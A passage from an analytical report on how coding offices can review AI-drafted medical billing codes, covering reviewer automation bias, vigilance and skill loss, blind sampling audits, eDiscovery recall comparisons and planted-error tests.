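One remedy, which Green also considers promising, is to have reviewers code all or part of the record before they see the draft. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research finding that this reduces over-reliance. It also addresses omissions directly, because a coder who has already written down respiratory failure will notice that the draft lacks it.

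If the reviewer codes every record from scratch, the AI serves as a second opinion and saves little labour, though the extra effort may still improve accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

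People who have committed to an answer may also defend it. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, even when the AI was right. Medical coders who did the same would reject correct drafts.

Before opening the draft, the reviewer could read the discharge summary and write down only the principal diagnosis and any condition likely to change the payment, rather than a full set of codes. This would take a few minutes and cover the most expensive omissions, although nobody seems to have tested it with coders.

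### Linking each code to its evidence

Many coding products highlight the passage that supports each code. When the highlighted passage is the right one, the reviewer can check a pneumonia code such as J18.9 by reading a sentence instead of searching the whole file.

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) tested how well software finds the passages that support a code, using hospital records in which professional coders had marked the evidence. The best model found at least one correct word or word fragment in about 80% of cases, though it seldom marked exactly the same words as the coders. Pointing to the right area is often enough, because the reviewer can read the surrounding text. The models were small and built on older technology, so current products may do better.

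Some codes are harder to link to evidence than others. Evidence for high blood pressure appeared 133 times in the records but in only eight wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", while evidence for a history of smoking appeared 20 times in 19 wordings. In one case, the coders had marked only "in the distant past", which makes no sense without the rest of the sentence. A screen should therefore show the highlighted words in their full context.

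Context also protects against one-sided evidence. One of the two teams that marked these records looked for sufficient evidence, or enough to justify the code. The other looked for complete evidence, or every relevant passage, and marked roughly three times as much per document. For the invented patient's kidney failure, a highlight on the first day's note would seem sufficient. But the reviewer needs the later note that rules it out, which a program trained to justify codes may never highlight.

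Highlighting cannot do the same for missing codes, because it starts from the codes in the draft. If the AI leaves out respiratory failure, the screen has no line for it, and the reviewer would have to suspect the omission before knowing where to look. Beckh and colleagues could test evidence for codes that their models had failed to predict because they already had the correct codes, which a reviewer doesn't have.

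Highlights may make omissions harder to find by drawing attention away from the rest of the record. This happened with older software that marked suspicious areas on medical images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the marks were wrong, readers missed cancers they had found without the software. A separate search could list every condition, abnormal result and treatment in the record that has no matching code. This would give the reviewer something to check, though it would also produce more false alarms.

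### Whether explanations make things worse

Many language models can also explain in ordinary prose why they chose a code. Green argued against showing such explanations because they can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes more recent evidence that this sometimes happens. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when the AI gave systematically biased recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists could see which cells the AI had detected, but some still made errors by following it.

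*Trusting the Tool* reports evidence that explanations help when they make checking easier than doing the task from scratch. A coloured area on a scan shows which part of the image the AI used, but the doctor still has to interpret the image. A quotation from the discharge summary, with a link to the page, lets a coder see within seconds whether the doctor recorded the diagnosis.

This reply works well for codes that depend on a single clear statement. It works less well for codes that depend on rules, such as those for choosing which of two conditions is the principal diagnosis. The AI can write a plausible paragraph for either choice, so the reviewer has to know the guidelines to judge it. An office would probably do better to show the passage and the relevant rule without the AI's argument. The rule must come from the official text, since a model can misquote it.

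### Confidence scores, reasons and second readers

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence could direct their attention to doubtful drafts, but it could also make them less careful with the others. In the invented office, 2,000 of the 4,000 drafts in the queue score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 140 of those are wrong. If seeing such a high score makes reviewers skim, and their catch rate for these drafts falls from 70% to 40%, they miss another 42 errors. There is little evidence on this question. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language from AI makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Marking the least certain codes may be safer than showing a high score for the whole draft, although it would not flag codes the AI left out.

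The effort of correcting a draft also affects whether reviewers reject it. Accepting a code usually takes one click, while changing it can mean searching a list of about 75,000. Beck and colleagues required a random half of their workers to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more wrong ones but also spoiled fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, but this difference disappeared when the team controlled for other factors. A coding office might still prefer to catch more errors, because letting an unsupported code through can cost far more than an unnecessary change. It can reduce the problem by making corrections quick, for example by listing neighbouring codes.

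Requiring reviewers to give a reason for accepting AI output would bring the effort of accepting it closer to that of rejecting it. No good experiment seems to have tested this. Reviewers might paste the same sentence into every record, which would improve the documentation without making the review more careful. If they instead had to select the passage that supports each expensive code, their reasons would be harder to fake and an auditor could check them.

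A second reviewer helps most if she works independently. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91% and miss 61 of the 680 errors. But some errors are hard for everyone. If each reviewer catches 95% of the easier half and 45% of the harder half, each still averages 70%, but together they miss about 104 errors, nearly all from the harder half.

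The benefit shrinks further if the second reader sees the first reader's answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of the label. A colleague's approval could therefore mislead a second reader much as an AI draft misleads the first.

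### What a 70% catch rate leaves behind

If reviewers in the invented office correct 70% of the wrong drafts they see, they fix 476 of the 680 and miss 204. Another 120 wrong drafts score above the threshold and go out unreviewed, so 324 of the month's 10,000 records stay wrong, a residual error rate of 3.24%.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the 3,320 correct drafts in the queue, they add about 33 wrong records, which brings the total to 357, or 3.57%. If they wrongly changed about 14%, they would add as many errors as they removed.

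| Catch rate | Wrong drafts that reviewers miss | Wrong records if reviewers add no errors | Wrong records if they spoil 1% of correct drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 476 | 596 | 629 |
| 50% | 340 | 460 | 493 |
| 70% | 204 | 324 | 357 |
| 90% | 68 | 188 | 221 |
| 100% | 0 | 120 | 153 |

Full review would do only slightly better if reviewers still caught 70% of errors and spoiled 1% of correct drafts. They would open the other 6,000 drafts, correct 84 of the 120 errors among them and spoil about 59 correct drafts, so total errors would fall from 357 to 332. An office in this position would gain more by raising the catch rate on the drafts it already reviews. A catch rate of 80% would bring the total down to 289.

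A single catch rate can also obscure which errors remain. Suppose 440 of the 680 wrong drafts contain a visibly wrong code, and the other 240 only leave something out. If reviewers catch 85% of the visible errors and 42.5% of the omissions, they correct 374 and 102, the same total of 476. Of the 204 errors they miss, 66 are visible and 138 are omissions. Better highlighting could help reviewers catch more of the visible errors but would do little for the omissions.

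## How attention changes over a day of reviewing

The 70% catch rate in the invented office is an average. A reviewer may not check the last draft of the afternoon as carefully as the first one of the morning. People tend to call any such lapse fatigue, but it can have four different causes:

- attention declines during a long watch
- errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them
- reviewers make too many decisions, or work too long
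- reviewers lose the skill to judge a draft because they no longer code records themselves

An office needs to know whether its reviewers miss errors because their attention has declined, because errors are rare, or because they have lost the skill to spot them. A break may help with the first problem but not the other two.

There is no measured catch rate for professional coders, so there is no reliable figure for how it changes over a day. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests and from radiologists.

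### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could keep watch before their performance suffered. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 steps. After the first half hour participants missed many more skips, and they did not improve for the rest of the session. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely.

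*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the attention of tank crews, reports that accuracy had dropped by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour period. Later experiments typically found the whole decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes.

A skipped step lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it, while a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between these experiments and medical screening, where the image stays visible until the expert moves on.

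Mammography is therefore a better comparison for coding. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. The share of cancers they found did not fall measurably over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case, while their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

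These results don't rule out a modest decline. For every five additional cases, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If the true factor were 0.994 throughout, the odds would be about a fifth lower by the 200th case. An earlier study of 610,104 women in Norway found a small drop. After 100 cases, radiologists detected 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. However, they may have put off difficult cases, which would distort the comparison.

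The English experts became a quarter faster without measurably missing more cancers, so an office shouldn't judge its reviewers by speed alone. Reviewers who approve records faster during the afternoon may be working more efficiently, or they may have stopped reading.

### Errors too rare to expect

People can also miss errors when they are fully rested. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005). Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

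*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them apart from other items, but they needed much stronger evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Smaller studies reported larger increases, so the true effect may be smaller. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

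The shift also grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point drop in the share of targets. At that rate, a reviewer in the invented office would be about half a standard deviation more reluctant to call a draft wrong under full review, where 8% of drafts are wrong, than under exception review, where 17% are. Nobody can convert that difference into a catch rate for coders, because the experiments used much simpler material than hospital records. But it gives an office reason to expect a lower catch rate under full review.

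The effect was stronger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Coders seldom get immediate feedback on each draft, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite. As examples of a category became rarer, they began to include things they had previously left out. A reviewer who did this would start "correcting" defensible codes. The two effects could occur together, since finding a missing code is a search and judging a drafted code is closer to classification.

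Some kinds of error can be rare even when errors overall are not. In a smartphone game based on airport baggage screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who corrects left-right mix-ups every day may stay alert to them but overlook a mistake that the AI makes twice a year.

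Boredom may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to participants' minds wandering from the task.

### Long shifts and heavy workloads

Radiologists make more mistakes late in long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews a study of ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final reports, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies in longer shifts, in busier shifts, and towards the end of a shift. These studies compared ordinary working days, so harder cases on busy days could explain some of the difference.

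Experiments show smaller and less consistent effects. In one, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones in 60 cases before and after a normal day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a similar test with chest scans, trainees' scores fell from 79% to 75% but qualified radiologists did not get worse, so experience may offer some protection.

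The difficulty of each decision might matter as well as the number of decisions. A reviewer has to keep the draft, the notes, the laboratory results and the coding rules in mind at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who watched three displays simultaneously began to do worse almost immediately. In other experiments, people who monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. The chapter calls these results perplexing, and they don't show how much a coder can handle.

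Self-reported tiredness is a poor substitute for counting errors. The readers who looked for broken bones reported more fatigue after work and were less accurate, but the researchers did not check whether the most tired made the most mistakes. In the chest scan test, the trainees became less accurate even though measures of fatigue were not consistently higher. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research linking fatigue scores to error rates. So a survey in which people say supervising AI exhausts them is evidence about their wellbeing, but doesn't show how many errors they miss.

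An office can learn more from its own logs if it puts the queue in random order. The share of wrong drafts should then be about the same all day, so a falling correction rate would mean that the reviewing had changed. Reviewers might be missing more errors or, like the mammogram readers, making fewer unnecessary changes. The office would have to recode some finished records to find out which.

### Losing the skill to check

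*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can erode the skills people need to supervise it. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they develop that knowledge only by applying it and seeing the results.

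Bainbridge also worried that former manual operators could rely on what they had learned before automation, but their successors would never get the chance to learn it. In a coding office, someone who coded by hand for 15 years may notice at once that a draft is missing the code for respiratory failure, while a new employee who has only reviewed drafts may not know what a complete set of codes looks like.

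Exception review can make this worse by removing the easy records. Reviewers then see mainly doubtful cases, and beginners lose the simple ones they would have practised on.

Bainbridge's essay is an argument with no measurements of its own, so an office can't use it to estimate how quickly coders lose their skills. Losing those skills is riskiest when the AI stops being useful, as can happen when a new classification comes into force, because the office then needs people who can still work without an AI draft.

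### When full review stops being better

Full review can leave more wrong records than exception review if its longer, duller queue lowers the catch rate. In the invented office, which has 800 errors a month, exception review leaves 324 wrong records if reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the records they check and add none of their own. That total includes 120 errors in records that nobody reviews. Full review leaves 240 wrong records at the same catch rate, but 400 if the rate falls to 50%.

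Reviewers under exception review see only 85% of the errors, so full review is better if its catch rate is more than 85% of the rate under exception review. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see under exception review, the two arrangements are equal when full review has a catch rate of 59.5%.

If reviewers introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts they see, full review leaves only 25 fewer wrong records than exception review, instead of 84 fewer. The break-even catch rate then rises to about 67%, so a drop of just over three percentage points in reviewers' catch rate would cancel the advantage of full review. Full review could easily cause a drop of that size, because reviewers would open two and a half times as many drafts and errors would be less than half as common.

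Better AI also makes the reviewer's job harder because it probably eliminates the obvious mistakes first. Suppose a new model produces 200 wrong drafts a month instead of 800. At the earlier catch rates of 95% for easy errors and 45% for hard ones, reviewers catch 70% of an even mix. If 50 of the new model's errors are easy and 150 are hard, equally attentive reviewers will catch only 57.5%. The true rate could be lower still because errors are now rarer.

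The office is still better off with the new model. Even at 57.5%, 85 of the AI's errors remain after full review, compared with 240 before. But the review achieves less, and it can eventually do more harm than good. The table shows how many errors reviewers must catch under full review to offset the correct drafts they spoil, if they still spoil 1%.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts that reviewers spoil | Catch rate needed to break even |
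|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 800 | 92 | 11.5% |
| 4% | 400 | 96 | 24% |
| 2% | 200 | 98 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99% |

Reviewers may also make fewer unnecessary changes when errors are rare, as people did in many of the search experiments, which would lower the break-even rates. An office should measure both missed errors and unnecessary changes again after every major improvement in the AI, because a catch rate from the previous year would be of little use.

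### Breaks, workload limits and practice

Laboratory research supports taking breaks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Studies of real workplaces give less support to compulsory breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a baggage security study that compared staff who screened for 20 minutes with staff who could stop whenever they wanted within an hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. A break partly reversed the mammogram readers' improvement in false alarms and did not help them find more cancers. The researchers recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the expert chooses. A coding office would probably do better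 to let reviewers choose their own breaks than to stop them every 20 minutes.

The radiology studies give some support for limits on shift length and daily volume, but they don't establish how many drafts a person can safely review. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest scheduling the most safety-critical work early in a shift, which in coding could mean reviewing the expensive claims first. This would be easy to try, though they present it as an idea for future research. Changing the order of cases within a short session did not help in a trial in the English screening programme. Pairs of experts who read batches of about 35 cases in opposite orders, so that they would not both reach the same case at the end, found no more cancers than pairs who read in the same order.

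The clock test only indirectly supports rotating staff between reviewing and other work, because its participants had a break instead of a different job. Rotation would at least shorten the time anyone spends on a monotonous queue.

More direct evidence supports mixing known errors into the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised hardly any more false alarms.

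When students had to look for two different letters, the extra displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared more often in them. Adding drafts that confuse left and right would therefore probably not make reviewers better at noticing missing diagnoses. Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven earlier remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Bainbridge also warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Offices may still want to plant errors to measure the catch rate, even if doing so does not improve attention.

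Exception review raises the share of errors in the queue without adding planted ones. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggested that AI could similarly raise the share of abnormal scans in radiology by removing the straightforward normal ones. They expected readers to detect more of the abnormalities as a result, but also to tire faster because the remaining cases would be harder.

Slowing reviewers down is less promising. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay before each answer did not eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets. A minimum time per draft would make it harder to approve records in bulk, but a reviewer could spend that time thinking about something else.

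Studies of feedback have had mixed results. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced the decline in performance during a long watch, but in the rare-target experiments, feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report anything. A weekly summary of missed errors might avoid that reluctance. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable harm from feedback given after a whole block of work, although all the evidence on that came from one publication. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading people about their performance can also help, but an office that did this would have trouble keeping reviewers' trust.

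To prevent loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Coders could similarly code a few records a week without the AI's draft, including some easy ones for beginners. Her essay doesn't test this or say how much practice is enough. But the practice would also give the office codes from people who had not seen the AI's draft, which it needs to compare its coders with the AI. The office could schedule more of this practice just after a new edition of the codes takes effect, when coders have the least experience with the changes and the AI may still be using the old rules.

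## Auditing the output and the reviewers

The acceptance rate, the share of drafts that reviewers accept, is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of accuracy. In the invented office, reviewers who correct 70% of the wrong drafts and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones accept about 87% of the 4,000 drafts in their queue. If they caught only 50% of the wrong drafts, the acceptance rate would rise to about 91%. It would also rise to about 91% if the reviewers stayed just as careful but the AI improved, so that about 480 wrong drafts reached them instead of 680. A manager who sees only the acceptance rate rise can't tell whether the reviewers have become less careful or the AI has improved.

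A lack of complaints doesn't show that the codes are correct. An insurer may query a code that costs it money, but it has little reason to point out one that the hospital forgot. Patients rarely check their codes, and a query can arrive long after payment. To estimate how many finished records are wrong, someone has to recode a random sample of them.

### Running the audit

1. Managers write down the error rate at which they will stop automatic release. They do this before anyone draws a sample, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards. The audit uses the same definition of an error as the baseline test.
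2. Each month, the office draws two random samples, one from the records it released unreviewed and one from those that reviewers finished.
3. Someone mixes the two samples and removes every sign of how the office handled each record. An expert who reviewed none of them then codes them from the full file, without seeing the AI's draft or the final codes.
4. A second expert settles each disagreement between the first expert and the finished record. This person sees both sets of codes but not where either came from.
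5. The office estimates the error rate for each group and for all its records, with an interval around each estimate.
6. It compares the result with the limit, corrects the wrong claims in the sample, and searches for other claims with the same errors.

The expert works blind for the same reason as the coders in the baseline test. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare checkers who know the earlier answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took cues from questioners who knew the answer. They argue that nobody can put a limit on the error in an estimate from such a check.

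Without the second expert, the audit would exaggerate the error rate. Gan and colleagues cite a British study of 50 hospital stays in which human coders got every code right for only 54% of the stays. CodaMetrix (2026), which sells autonomous coding, puts agreement between coders at around 50%, though it does not explain how it measured this. If an office with long records counted every mismatch as an error, it might conclude that half its claims were wrong.

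### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose the invented office samples 300 records from each group in one month.

| Group | Records | Wrong in sample | Error rate (95% interval) | Wrong records in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released unreviewed | 6,000 | 6 of 300 | 2.0% (0.7% to 4.3%) | 120 (44 to 258) |
| Finished by reviewers | 4,000 | 18 of 300 | 6.0% (3.6% to 9.3%) | 240 (about 140 to 370) |
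| All records | 10,000 | 24 of 600 | 3.6% (2.2% to 5.0%) | 360 (about 220 to 500) |

If the office repeated the audit many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The six errors give an estimate of 120 wrong records among the 6,000 released, but the real number could plausibly be as low as 44 or as high as 258.

If the office found no errors in a sample of 300 released records, it could claim only that the error rate is probably below about 1%, or 60 records a month. If 1% of the released records were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20. A quick way to get this upper limit after an error-free sample is to divide 3 by the sample size.

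The last row weights each group by its share of the month's work. Dividing 24 errors by 600 records would give 4%, which is too high because reviewed records are wrong three times as often as unreviewed ones and make up half the sample but only 40% of the month's work. The reviewers started with the doubtful drafts, of which 17% were wrong, so the higher error rate doesn't mean that review made the records worse.

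Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. If the office sampled 1,200 unreviewed records and found 24 errors, the estimate would still be 2%, with an interval of 1.3% to 3.0%. The interval would be about half as wide, but the audit would take four times the work.

The same audit can measure the catch rate on real errors if the office kept the AI's original drafts. In the sample of 300 reviewed records, about 51 of the original drafts would be wrong. If reviewers had corrected 36 of them, the catch rate would be 71%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 83%. Auditors can also compare the draft, the finished record and the expert's answer to count the correct drafts that reviewers made wrong.

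### Sampling the discard pile in lawsuits

Lawyers have argued about this kind of audit for more than a decade. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that respond to the other side's requests, and lawyers often don't read the documents that software ranks as unlikely to be responsive. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the process finds. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines another measure, elusion, as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

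A federal court in Illinois set out a full procedure in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Where a party used software to exclude documents, it had to draw 500 documents at random from those it had accepted, 500 from those a person had rejected, and 2,000 from those nobody had read. An expert then coded all 3,000 in one batch, without knowing which pile any document came from. The party scaled each result up to the size of its pile and calculated

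recall = responsive documents found / (found + wrongly rejected by people + never read).

Under the order, 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but not decisive. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or duplicated others. If the rejected or unread piles held a substantial number of important documents, the party had to continue the review and repeat the audit as needed.

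A test that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 shows why both the documents a review keeps and the ones it discards need sampling. A 24-person team, helped by ranking software, reviewed about 45,000 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team checked its discarded documents in the standard way and concluded that it had found 100% of the responsive documents. When an expert coded a random sample of the whole collection, the estimate was 64%.

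Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the software had shown the team about three-quarters of the collection, including 97% of the documents the expert considered responsive. But the team had read and rejected about a third of those responsive documents, and checking the unread documents could not reveal those mistakes. The invented office would have the same problem if it audited only unreviewed releases, since a reviewer has already checked about two-thirds of its wrong records.

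Losses at successive steps also compound. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search that finds 70% of the relevant documents, software that picks out 80% of those, and reviewers who recognise 75% of the relevant documents the software picks out. The whole process finds only 42% of the relevant documents. In the invented office, the confidence threshold sends 85% of the AI's errors to reviewers, who correct 70% of them, so the process removes 59.5% of the errors.

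Elusion, the share of discarded documents that were in fact responsive, can make a review look more complete than it is. *Results Are In*, written by the study's lead author, Keeling, on the blog of the company whose AI tool he tested, gives the team's elusion as 3%, but only about 7% of all the documents were responsive. An office that reports an error rate for released drafts, such as 2%, should also report what share of all the AI's errors those drafts contain, which might be 15%.

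Recall is also harder to estimate than the sample size suggests. Lawyers often sample about 2,400 documents because that gives a margin of error of two percentage points for a simple proportion, but a recall estimate uses only the responsive documents in the sample. The Redgrave expert coded 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive ones, so the 64% recall estimate has an interval of 52% to 75%.

Researchers who use language models face the same difficulty. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people with GPT-5.4 at choosing studies for a literature review. Both found 82% to 83% of 316 eligible records. But the team verified eligibility only for records that someone had selected for a full reading, so the figures leave out any eligible study that everyone had discarded.

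A targeted search can supplement the random sample. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a 2023 case in which searching the discarded documents for one extra term cast doubt on an elusion test. A coding office could search its released claims for patients who take insulin but have no diabetes code. Such a search may expose a repeated omission that the random sample missed, but it can't provide an error rate because the records it finds are not a random sample.

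### Whether people are a sound reference

In the Redgrave study, an AI tool found 88% of the responsive documents, while the team found 64%. Cormack and Grossman object that the study compared different tasks. The team's result counted only documents that its reviewers had approved, while the AI's choices were counted without review. If reviewers had to approve the documents in both cases, the AI process would find 59.5% and the team's process 64%. Without that review, the AI process would find 88% and the team's process 97%, but the team would hand over far more irrelevant documents. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the comparison because they developed a rival method that does well in their reanalysis.

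Grossman and Cormack also question whether any reviewer's judgments can be treated as the truth. In the studies they cite, the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between two professional reviews was only 0.16 to 0.35. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.81. They consider 65% recall and 65% precision a good result when measured against a second expert's judgments, because one expert who read everything would do about that well.

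Others conclude from such figures that machines should do more of the judging. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) claims that researchers have consistently found computer-assisted review more accurate than human review. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), language models checked individual lines of legal invoices with an F-score of up to 81%, compared with 43% for the best group of people. Ordinary reviewers may well be less accurate than machines at tasks like these. But measuring accuracy still requires an answer key, and an office that lets the AI write the key can no longer detect the AI's mistakes.

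Medical coders are probably a better reference than document reviewers, because they work from detailed official guidelines. In Shing and colleagues' study, the two teams' codes overlapped by 73% on outpatient notes. An office can use expert codes to track whether its work is getting better or worse, but a difference of a percentage point or two between offices may come more from the experts than from the quality of the work.

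The Redgrave expert re-examined 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had accepted, this time with the AI's reasons available, and changed his mind on 10. Keeling takes this as evidence that the AI can help an expert find what he missed. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether the reasons were right or merely persuasive, or whether they could have led the expert to reverse correct decisions. A coding audit can avoid this ambiguity if the second expert sees two unlabelled sets of codes without supporting arguments and reviews disagreements in both directions.

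### Planting known errors

An audit of 300 reviewed records contains only about 50 drafts that were wrong before review. An office can test its reviewers on more errors by planting them in the queue. If reviewers correct 70 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate on those errors is 70%, with an interval of 60% to 79%.

Airports have long tested screeners this way. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that American checkpoints would soon get a system that inserts fictional images of guns and other threats into the X-rays of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported a threat, the system revealed whether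 it was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without the added image.

Auditors at the same airport also tried to smuggle real prohibited items through, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who did well on the planted images were more likely to find the real items. But they caught planted threats more often than real ones, and Buser and colleagues warn that a 90% score on planted images does not mean someone would detect 90% of actual threats.

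Screeners can sometimes tell that an image has been planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners judged that 34% of the planted images contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Average scores at Buser's airport also rose over four years. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, so Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest ones when the average approaches 90%.

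A coding office could make the same mistake by planting only obvious errors. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of visibly wrong codes and 42.5% of omissions, as in the earlier example. An office that planted only visibly wrong codes would measure a catch rate of 85%, although the rate for its real mix of errors is 70%. The office should plant copies of errors that its audits have found, including missing codes, in about the same proportions. It can then compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate from the blind audit to see whether the planted errors are too easy to catch.

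Judging individual reviewers by how many planted errors they catch takes a lot of data. At the airport, about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough indication, but it took an average of 214 to reach the reliability that researchers recommend for decisions about individuals. If ten coders share 100 planted errors a month, each sees ten, and a coder who catches seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

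The most important safeguard is to keep planted errors out of claims, because otherwise the office would be sending a code it knew to be false. The software should block every draft with a planted error from release, and someone should check each day that the number removed matches the number planted. The patient's real draft then goes through the normal process. The office should also keep the planted drafts out of the AI's training data and its ordinary error statistics. Reviewers should know that errors are planted, but not where.

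The ICO, the British data protection regulator, suggests a similar test in *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI. It lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

### Overbilling and underbilling

An office should report overcharges and undercharges separately. If one unsupported code overcharges Medicare by $4,400 and one missing code costs the hospital $4,400, the net error is zero, but the hospital still has to repay the overcharge.

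An auditor who only checks whether the record supports the codes on the claim will overlook undercharges from missing codes, which is another reason for the auditor to code the record from scratch.

Reviewers can also correct errors in one direction more often than the other without intending to, especially if managers praise them for recovering revenue. The office can test for this by comparing their corrections with the errors the audit found in the AI's original drafts. If half of those payment errors are overcharges but only a tenth of the reviewers' corrections lower a payment, the reviewers are missing more overcharges than undercharges, which could look like upcoding to an investigator.

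Splitting the results this way leaves few errors in each group. Two overcharges in 300 records give an estimated rate of 0.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The office may need to pool several months of results or draw an extra sample of expensive claims.

### Drift after a change of codes

A monthly sample can miss a serious problem that affects few records. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 unreviewed records involve a diagnosis code that changed on 1 October, and the AI gets half of them wrong. The error rate for the whole group rises from 2% to about 3%, so a sample of 300 would contain nine errors on average instead of six, a difference that chance alone often produces.

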